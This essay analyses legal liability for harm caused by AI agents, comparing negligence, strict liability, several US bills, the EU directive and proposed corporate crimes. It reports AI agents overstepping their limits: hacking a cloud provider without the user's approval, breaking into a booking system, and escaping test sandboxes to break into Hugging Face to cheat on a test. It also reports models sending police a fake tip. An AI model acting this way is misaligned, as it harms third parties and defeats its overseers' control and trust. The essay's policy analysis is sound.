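If only the deployer is liable, the caterer pays. That seems fair up to a point, because the caterer could have given the agent a restricted account, which would have stopped it from installing the program. But the laboratory, unlike the caterer, can change how the model behaves when it meets an obstacle, and can do so for every customer at once. Under this rule it would owe the venue nothing, however badly it had trained the model. The caterer also may not have $100,000 to pay the venue.

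If the law makes only the developer liable, whether that is the laboratory or the software firm, a caterer that deploys the agent has much less reason to be careful. It could leave the approval step off to save ten minutes a day, since someone else would pay for any damage.

### Sharing the loss

The law can hold several parties liable at once instead of choosing one. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of them. The party that pays can then demand contribution, which is reimbursement from the others for their shares.

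Suppose a court finds the laboratory 50 per cent responsible, the software firm 20 per cent and the caterer 30 per cent. The venue can collect all $100,000 from the laboratory, which can then claim $20,000 from the software firm and $30,000 from the caterer. If the caterer is bankrupt, the other two have to cover its $30,000. Under a rule of separate shares, the venue would bear that loss and get only $70,000. But joint liability can leave a rich defendant with a small share of the blame paying for everyone, so many US states have limited the rule.

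Another approach is to hold liable whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, a principle that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. If training a model to stop at logins it has no permission to pass would cost the developer $3 million, and restricting an agent's account would cost each customer $200 in staff time, the cheaper precaution depends on the number of customers. If 50,000 firms use agents built on the model, the developer's precaution costs $60 per firm, so the developer should take it. With 5,000 firms it costs $600 per firm, and the customers should restrict their agents' accounts instead.

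A court will rarely have such figures, and often neither precaution is enough alone. The principle still helps decide who should have which duty. The laboratory can improve the model's general behaviour most cheaply, and only the caterer knows which passwords it handed over.

### Singapore's test case

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies negligence and strict liability to a similar case. IMDA convened more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta staff speaking for themselves. They considered only civil claims and made no policy recommendations.

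In one hypothetical, Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by Company Y, whose terms forbid illegal uses and make users responsible for whatever the agent does. She gives it access to a document containing her card details, stored with cloud provider Z, and tells it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The hack prolongs the outage and makes other customers' files public, and thieves use some of them to steal identities. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would normally have consulted Alice about such a serious step, but didn't because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

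Under negligence, Z and the other customers must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that harm to them was foreseeable. It was less sure that the customers' relationship with Company Y was close enough, because a duty to people Y had never dealt with would be close to a duty to everyone.

The group then asked what each party controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it.

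| Party | What it controls | What care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on the model's output | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses |
| Tool provider | The software that clicks and types in the browser | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked properly |
| Company Y | The agent's design and approval features | Test how often the agent disobeys or breaks the law; let users supervise it |
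| Alice | Her instructions and how closely she watches | What a reasonable non-technical user would do |
| Cloud provider Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had |

Alice did roughly what anyone could ask of her, since having to watch the agent at midnight would defeat the purpose of having one. The group also saw that if the agent knowingly ignored her instruction, better wording would probably have made no difference. However, an agent's written reasoning does not always accurately record why it acted.

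The claimants must also show that their loss was not too remote. Usually the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. The group gave the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. Its deployer might not have expected theft, but should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money. This reasoning is harder to apply when an agent asked to book a class hacks a cloud provider, because the hack goes so far beyond that task. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so the surprise was foreseeable. Taken literally, that would make every accident foreseeable, and the group accepted that somebody would still have to define the type of harm.

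The group concluded that the hack could have happened even if every party took reasonable care. In that case, Z and its customers would bear their own losses.

Under strict liability, the law could make a defined group, such as the model developer and any deployer, liable from the start. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the cost through contribution claims against each other, according to how much each controlled. Dividing the cost could be slow and technical, so a statute might name one party to pay the victim first. Supporters thought strict liability would spare victims from tracing a fault through training, design and deployment. Critics worried about open-ended claims, careless users, and a rule that treats a firm with good safeguards the same as one with none.

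The group discussed some compromises. The law could confine strict liability to high-risk uses or to consumer products, cap the damages, or cover only harm within one or two steps of the agent. With a one-step limit, Z might recover but the victims of identity theft might not. The law could instead keep negligence but presume certain facts in the victim's favour.

Most of the group thought existing common law could deal with many cases, though proving them would be expensive. The caterer's case supports this view. Turning off the approval step and handing over an administrator's password looks careless, so the venue would have a good negligence claim against the caterer if a court recognised a duty, though a claim against the laboratory would be much harder to win. Alice's case is more useful for testing reforms because nobody was obviously careless. IMDA notes that with the most advanced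 models, control may shift towards the developer, which would strengthen the argument for making the developer pay.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, puts most of the responsibility on developers. A developer would owe damages for harm caused by careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if it sold a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, so the claimant might not have to identify the exact flaw in the model.

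The deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The caterer did neither. It was careless with passwords, but it used a purchasing agent to make purchases. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the caterer from the case. The venue could still try an ordinary negligence claim under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. Without that claim, the bill would excuse the kind of recklessness that a developer-only rule tends to encourage.

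If the developer is bankrupt, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the caterer may owe whatever the developer would have owed. The caterer can then try to recover that amount, along with its legal costs, from the developer. This gives an American business a reason to find out who made a cheap foreign agent before buying it. It also exposes a small firm to the full cost of a flaw it could not have found.

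The bill needs redrafting in at least two places. If developer and deployer are both at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole harm, so it is unclear whether the venue or the remaining defendant bears the loss when one defendant cannot pay. The bill is also meant to cover harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. If courts read that list literally, neither an incorporated venue nor Hugging Face could sue under the bill.

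*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says the bill's most notable problem is that it would apply to any lawsuit started after it passes, even over earlier harm. Developers could not go back and take precautions, so covering earlier harm would compensate past victims without making past products safer.

### The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts

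Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reported that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The venue would then not have to show what a careful laboratory would have done differently, which is its main difficulty in suing the laboratory. The result would depend on whether the final text treats the laboratory, the software firm or both as the developer.

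The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is mainly about government testing of the most advanced models. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the discussion draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

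The word "unintended" fits the venue's case, since nobody wanted the agent to break in. It is less clear whether the word applies when a user orders a break-in that the developer tried to prevent, so the clause needs to specify whose intention counts.

Neither draft nor the AI LEAD Act had become law by early December. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would apply to both operators and developers, but only for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

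### Two model bills and the contracts they would void

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written two bills for legislators to adapt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is meant for US states and comes closest to covering the whole chain. It would treat an advanced model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If the model is defective, the developer, any distributor and the deployer would be jointly and severally liable so far as each helped cause the harm. Courts would divide the cost according to each party's part in the harm and in the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm.

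This would help the venue. The laboratory could not escape liability by pointing out that the caterer had switched off the approval step, but it could recover part of the money from the caterer for that reason. Under the bill, the court would also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. An approval screen that requires approval for every mouse click might therefore not protect the laboratory, since most customers would turn it off. If the court found no defect, the venue would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

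The other bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability on the developers of the most powerful models, but only for catastrophes. It defines these as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in a single event or over 12 months. Deployers and users would be exempt. The venue's $100,000 loss is far below the threshold. If the same model wiped the bookings of 10,000 such venues in a year, the losses would total $1 billion, though a court might not count lost bookings as property damage.

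The institute argues that AI companies use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. Company Y's terms in the Singapore case shifted liability to Alice in a similar way. In the caterer's case, the laboratory's contract might require the software firm to indemnify it, that is, to pay its legal costs and damages. Without a ban on such clauses, the software firm would have to pay even if the venue won its case against the laboratory. Both model bills would void such a promise to the developer of an advanced model. But the product liability bill would still let the software firm demand an indemnity from the caterer.

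The AI LEAD Act would also forbid developers' contracts with deployers from waiving rights or "unreasonably" limiting liability. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for fair agreements between companies with equal bargaining power. For example, a large bank might want a developer to remove a safeguard that interferes with the bank's own security tests, and agree to bear the extra risk. A complete ban on limiting liability would make the developer charge more or refuse. Such a ban is easier to defend for standard terms than for negotiated contracts, because a caterer who clicks "I agree" hasn't negotiated anything.

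### Weil's case for strict developer liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil argued that liability should go beyond product defects and that the law should treat training and deploying the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous activities, like blasting.

In a negligence case, Weil notes, a claimant normally points to a precaution the defendant should have taken, such as a test it skipped. But nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably do what its developer wants, so a developer can take every recognised precaution and still leave a serious risk. The only precaution left may be to delay the model or not build it, and courts rarely find a company negligent for carrying on its business at all. Strict liability would make the developer count the remaining risk as a cost when deciding whether to go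 ahead. Weil would add punitive damages for some risks of harm too large to compensate afterwards. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, by the lawyer Donald Hawthorne, raises the same doubt about negligence where reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

US courts could in principle adopt Weil's rule without a statute, but their usual test for abnormally dangerous activities makes that difficult. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Weil has a good argument on the second condition, at least for training, because very few companies train advanced models. The first condition fits a model that could help someone make a biological weapon much better than one that deletes a user's calendar.

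The Singapore group disagreed about a similar English rule, from an 1868 case in which water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the water's escape. Others did not want to classify AI agents as dangerous things.

Another objection is that a developer-only rule lets careless deployers off. A statute could easily fix this by making the laboratory pay the venue regardless of fault and letting the laboratory recover a share from the caterer if it proves the caterer was careless. Unlike most venues, the laboratory has the money and expertise to bring a claim against the caterer.

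### The White House's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reported. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of control.

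On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The task force did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

Relying on lawsuits has advantages. Courts can deal with accidents that no regulator predicted, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to use what it knows about its own models. But existing law generally makes creators liable only if they were careless or sold something defective, which leaves the venue with the problems of proof that the Singapore group described. Bessent's stated principle is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law. The administration has not relied on lawsuits alone. By 4 December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the task force had given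 developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

### Shielding developers, or starting with the user

Some legislators would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in 2025. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports that the bill would shield developers from lawsuits if they published information about how they trained their models and what the models were meant to do. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Lummis's office argued that current rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools", according to NBC News.

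This argument works best for AI that gives advice. A radiologist who uses software to examine a scan can disagree with it before treating anyone. Similarly, US law already lets drug makers meet their duty to warn, in most cases, by warning the doctor rather than the patient. But an agent may act before any professional sees what it is doing. The caterer could not reject the break-in before it happened, partly because it had given up the chance to do so.

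The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill before the state Senate, would give developers broader protection. A developer would be protected if it had not caused "critical harms" intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could meet these conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This is nearly the reverse of the Future of Life Institute's approach to catastrophes. A developer that published good documents but carelessly ignored them might be safe from claims, unless a court found its conduct reckless.

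Another approach starts with the user, who chooses the task, gets most of the benefit and may be the only person who knows its purpose. If a user orders an agent to hack a rival, it seems natural to hold the user responsible first. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

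The Singapore group thought existing law can hold the person behind an agent responsible when the agent does as instructed. That reasoning is much weaker when the agent departs from its instructions. The caterer asked for a date in June and did not ask the agent to commit burglary. Alice had expressly told her agent to check with her. A rule that looks first at the instructions would either hold both of them liable for a choice they did not make or leave the victims with nobody to sue. The rule could still be useful for instructions such as "do whatever it takes", which make harm more likely.

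### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers defective AI systems placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even without proof of carelessness. Makers of defective components are liable too, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim from the importer. When several companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, and none of them can use a contract to exclude what it owes the victim.

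The directive also requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the company fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

Only individuals can claim under these rules, so neither the venue nor Hugging Face could use them. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, and not for anything they use exclusively for work. In the Singapore case, thieves took money from people whose files leaked. The directive would probably not help those people, because their files were exposed rather than destroyed and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It suits a home robot that breaks a customer's leg much better than an agent that hacks a business. National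 negligence law still applies alongside it, including to careless deployers.

The rules would lead to quite different results for the venue, assuming that the model is advanced enough for each bill to cover it.

| Rule | Who could owe the venue its $100,000 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, most likely the caterer | Existing law |
| AI LEAD Act | The laboratory or software firm, or the caterer if neither can answer; a company may be unable to sue | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
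| CLAIM Act | The developer, even if careful | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | The developer | Discussion draft |
| Model product liability bill | Each company that contributed, if the model was defective | Model for state legislatures |
| Model bill on catastrophes | Nobody, because the loss is too small | Model legislation |
| EU directive | Nobody, because the venue is a company | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

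### Open-weight models that others have altered

Suppose the software firm instead used a free model that someone online had already altered so that it no longer tended to refuse hacking tasks. The laboratory that released the weights can't see who is using them or take them back, whereas a developer that provides access through its own servers can cut a customer off. The person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money.

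The AI LEAD Act excuses the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". A change counts as one only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. People routinely strip the safeguards from popular open models, so a laboratory would find it hard to argue that it had not anticipated this, and could still face a claim that its model was defective. The person who stripped the safeguards might escape liability as a developer, because the Act applies the same definition to deployers that modify a system.

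The model product liability bill is stricter with the laboratory, which would have to prove that someone else's alteration was substantial and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would any change the laboratory should have known its release would make possible. The catastrophe bill would hold the laboratory strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from its released weights or from models derived from them. The EU exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable as the manufacturer.

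A laboratory facing the stricter rules might stop releasing weights, which would hurt researchers, small companies and anyone who wants to keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the laboratory knows before release that it can never recall the model, so a sensible compromise would be to judge it mainly on what it did before then. The product liability bill already directs courts to consider whether a developer tested how its model behaves after somebody fine-tunes the safeguards away. A laboratory would have a reasonable defence if it ran these tests and found little danger, but not if it found that the model was capable of hacking and released it anyway.

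### Agents from several companies

The caterer's agent may also give work to agents made by other companies. Suppose it asks a scheduling agent to free the June date. The scheduling agent then asks a third company's agent to open the booking system, wrongly describing the system as the caterer's own. The third agent gets in and deletes the bookings. Each request looks fairly ordinary alone, and no person chose this combination of agents.

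Srinivasan explains why existing rules fit this case badly. The maker of a sound component is usually not liable for a dangerous finished product, because the company that assembled the product chose the parts. Here an agent chose the components while it was working, and its developer may never have heard of the other two companies. An employer's liability depends on finding somebody who authorised the work, but the caterer may not know that the third agent exists. California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't settle how the three companies should divide the loss.

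Under joint and several liability, the venue could at least recover money if it showed that each company it sued had contributed to the harm. Srinivasan thinks showing this is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents. She would require a log of every handoff showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Signed delegation records could supply part of this, but they would show what an agent was allowed to do, not necessarily what it was told to do.

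Finally, she proposes that legislators choose an allocation rule in advance. They could make all the developers jointly liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption seems the most practical for a victim, because the venue would have one obvious company to sue. That company is also well placed to prevent the harm, since it can restrict which outside agents its agent may hire and require them to keep logs.

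*Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, suggests what to do when the logs are missing. Two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from, so the court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet wasn't his. The case is an imperfect match because both hunters had been careless, and the three agent companies may not have been. But if the law required a log of every handoff, a company that failed to keep one would at least have been careless about that, and a court could fairly make it prove that its agent was not to blame.

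## A criminal offence for companies whose agents cause harm

If the laboratory pays the venue $100,000 for the damage to its booking system, the dispute ends without a criminal conviction. Some lawyers and legislators think the worst failures should also be punished as crimes. In August 2026 Slabe proposed a new corporate offence for AI companies. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill that would extend the federal hacking statute to the companies that make and run AI agents.

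### What a conviction adds to damages

A court can't imprison a company, but Slabe argues that punishing one still affects people, because shareholders lose money and senior staff may lose their reputations and careers. He concedes that charging a company, "an entity with no soul to damn and no body to kick", may seem no more natural than charging an AI.

In his view, a conviction also publicly condemns the conduct, unlike an award of damages. The court can order the company to withdraw a model or hold back a capability. It can also put the company on probation and make it build a compliance programme under supervision.

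Probation has a mixed record. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, exploded and killed eight people, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of six felonies. The fine was only $3 million, but the judge also put the company on probation for five years, which let him question it about its safety work and impose conditions on how it cleared trees near its power lines. During the probation, the company's equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended, the judge called the company "a continuing menace to California". A judge supervising an AI laboratory would have a harder job, because few people outside the industry know how to contain an advanced model.

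Critics of corporate criminal liability doubt that criminal prosecution is needed here. Vikramaditya Khanna, an American law professor, argued in 1996 that civil penalties could do nearly everything useful that corporate convictions do, while requiring the state to prove less. California's civil suit against OpenAI fits that argument. A conviction can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 28,000 US employees, collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

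Public condemnation is the benefit of a criminal conviction that civil courts are least able to provide, because companies often settle without admitting fault. But the July break-in has already led to two lawsuits against OpenAI and a Senate hearing, and fifteen states have demanded answers from the company, so a conviction might add less condemnation than Slabe expects.

The threat of prosecution could also make companies disclose less. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own test records after OpenAI's announcement, and then disclosed them. If each intrusion might have been a crime, its lawyers would probably have advised it to keep quiet for as long as the law allowed. According to a *Lawfare* analysis that Slabe cites, the new state AI laws arguably did not require even the Hugging Face incident to be reported, so that could be a long time. A legislature that creates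 the offence would therefore need to require companies to report incidents, or promise leniency to those that come forward.

### The failure-to-prevent offence

To convict a company of Slabe's offence, a prosecutor would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute
- the defendant developed and deployed that system

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm or from materially helping or encouraging it.

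The prosecutor would not have to show that the AI knew or intended anything, so the court would avoid the hardest question raised by Diamantis's employee rule. How much the offence covered would depend on the threshold, for which Slabe gives no figure. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a victim can usually sue once its losses reach $5,000 in a year. The offence would cover a great many software accidents if the threshold were that low, and almost nothing if it were $1 billion.

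Deployment would include using a system internally as well as releasing it. Without that definition, the offence would not cover the July break-in, because OpenAI had not released its research prototype. But the offence would apply only to a defendant that both developed and deployed the system. That excludes the caterer, which bought its purchasing agent, however careless the caterer was with the administrator's password. A company that downloads somebody else's model, removes the safeguards and deploys it might also escape liability, unless courts counted the alteration as development.

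### The British model

Slabe bases his proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since September 2025. Section 199 applies to large organisations, broadly those that meet two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The prosecution must prove that somebody associated with the organisation, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit it.

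Suppose a salesman at a large double-glazing firm lies to customers about how much they will save on heating. He wants his commission, but he also intends the firm to win the contracts. A court will convict the firm unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that its procedures for preventing fraud were reasonable in all the circumstances. The firm has to prove this because it holds the evidence. It might point to recorded sales calls and a commission scheme that pays nothing on cancelled orders.

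British juries have seldom had to judge such a defence, even though a similar offence for bribery has existed since 2011. One did in 2018, when Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, argued that a business so small needed no elaborate policy against bribes. The jury convicted it, even though it had reported the bribes itself. Larger companies have tended to settle. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million to end a British bribery case without a conviction. Slabe values convictions but accepts that they would be rare, and says the purpose is to change how companies behave.

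Slabe's version leaves out an important part of the British offence. It requires only harm, whereas section 199 requires a crime by the salesman, who must have acted dishonestly. If a company built and ran an AI scheduling system for hospitals, and an ordinary fault wiped 10,000 appointments, the company might have to prove in a criminal court that it had been careful. Legislators could limit the offence to acts that would be crimes if a person did them, but the court would then have to decide what the agent could be said to have known. It would be simpler to limit the offence to a list of harms, such as break-ins, deaths and damage to power or water supplies.

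He also drops the requirement of an intention to benefit the company, and this change is better justified. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and a company that wants to know what its models can do gains nothing from a false score.

### Why keep a defence at all

Under strict liability, the court would not have to consider what precautions the company took. Slabe is sympathetic to it for damages, and accepts it for regulatory failures such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. He rejects it for a serious crime because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation the offence is meant to express.

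He also fears that it would deter useful work. He argues that society loses little if strict liability discourages some transport of nuclear waste, which serves one purpose, but that AI has far more uses. This argument is weaker, because he is willing to consider strict liability for damages, which would also make careful laboratories pay. The stigma of a conviction is a better reason for treating criminal liability differently from liability for damages.

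### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Murphy would amend the CFAA rather than create a separate offence based on harm. The statute probably does not now cover a company whose agents choose their own target. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not consider a charge under the current statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

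Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an escape could say it did not know its agents might do this. But a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is entering a particular company's servers. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 ruling that let a CFAA claim against Porsche go ahead over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, though Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars.

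*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of the bill's tests for liability. An operator, the bill's word for a deployer, would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

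It is unclear whether the operator's test requires the agent or the operator to be reckless. If the operator must know that its agent will hack, the test adds little to existing law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) instead describes liability for "reckless deployment" by users and "reckless design" by AI firms. On that reading, an operator would be guilty if it saw a serious risk of hacking and deployed the agent anyway.

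The two accounts also differ on the level of fault required of developers. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which would cover a company that never thought about the risk. Recklessness normally requires that someone was aware of the risk. Negligence would be much easier for a prosecutor to prove, but courts are reluctant to allow severe punishment for carelessness alone.

葉 reports that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could both bring cases against operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. States often enforce federal statutes through civil suits, but the Justice Department normally prosecutes federal crimes, so letting states bring criminal charges would be a large change. The bill's civil liability would presumably let victims such as Hugging Face sue too, since the CFAA already lets victims sue over violations.

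The senators announced the legislation on 1 October, according to a Hawley press release carried by Targeted News Service, and Graham reported the same day that they had introduced it. It has not become law, but some senators are willing to punish companies for what their AI does. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed another Hawley bill, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

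### The hearing of 30 September

The day before he announced the bill with Murphy, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In an earlier letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he asked 16 questions and called the July test and the company's reported failure to contain the damage "reckless", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Altman declined to attend the hearing. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that the company was working with both parties on safety legislation.

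Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that a company should answer for it if the company makes it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, describes him as pushing for strict developer liability, which goes further than his bill appears to. Most of the other Republicans were warier of regulation. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said voluntary commitments were not enough. The day before, President Trump had announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which he called "morally binding".

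Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the July incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". But his recommendations relied mostly on civil law. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices could already support cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also suggested a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers over agents' cyberattacks, and strict liability for serious injury or death. He saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent could limit it.

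The technical witnesses mainly wanted more information from the companies, much of which a prosecutor would also need. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public disclosure of incidents and of what models can do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted companies to give independent researchers the same access as employees while a model is in development, and to preserve their agents' written reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted companies to disclose their incident logs to outsiders.

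### The July break-in under both proposals

Neither proposal could apply to the July break-in, because the US Constitution forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened. The comparison below assumes that both proposals were already in force and that the bill's operator test is met only if the operator was reckless.

| | Failure-to-prevent offence | Bill, operator's test | Bill, developer's test |
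|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Any harm above a threshold | Damage or loss from hacking | Hacking |
| Fault | Lack of reasonable precautions | Awareness of a serious risk | Lack of reasonable safeguards against a known or knowable ability to hack |
| Who must prove it | The company must disprove it | The prosecutor | The prosecutor |
| Standard | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |

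Under the failure-to-prevent offence, the first dispute would be over whether the harm was large enough to meet the threshold. Hugging Face's loss may consist mostly of the cost of investigating the break-in and repairing its systems. If that cost exceeded the threshold, OpenAI would have to defend its precautions, since it plainly developed and deployed the models.

Cohen and colleagues give a timeline that would matter in such a trial. The test environment had one link to the outside, through another company's software. On 9 July the agents found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, where they took about 17,000 actions in less than two days. OpenAI would need to show that it had tested the link for weaknesses and had a sensible way to notice and stop unexpected traffic during those two days. It would also have to explain how it responded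 to the earlier escapes that California alleges.

The same evidence would decide the developer's test under the bill. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. But the burden of proof would be on the prosecution, whereas under the failure-to-prevent offence it is on OpenAI. If jurors thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the precautions were reasonable, they would convict under the offence, because OpenAI had not shown that they probably were, but acquit under the bill, because a 30 per cent chance is a reasonable doubt.

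The operator's test would require evidence of what people at OpenAI actually thought. An email warning that the agents might get through the link, followed by a decision to run the agents anyway, would be strong evidence of recklessness. If nobody had considered the possibility, the company might have been careless but not reckless.

Anthropic's incidents could be judged differently. Its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, although it had told the models that they had no access. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would probably have revealed the error, so Anthropic might struggle to prove that it took reasonable precautions. But a company that believes its environment is sealed is not consciously running the risk of an escape, so the operator's test would probably not cover Anthropic. That result is uncomfortable because OpenAI would face more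 legal risk for knowing about its link than Anthropic would for failing to check.

### What counts as a reasonable precaution

Juries would have little settled practice to go by, and NIST has not yet written the standards that the Stop Rogue AI Act would require. In the meantime, a court could look at a company's own safety policy and its competitors' practices.

A company's precautions can be inadequate even if they match its competitors'. In 1932 an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tugs had none, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On that reasoning, OpenAI could not defend itself just by showing that agents had escaped at Anthropic and Meta too. Hand's case was civil, and a criminal court might be more forgiving because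 people are entitled to fair warning of what is a crime. Even so, the US Supreme Court has accepted since at least 1913 that a criminal law can depend on a judgment of degree.

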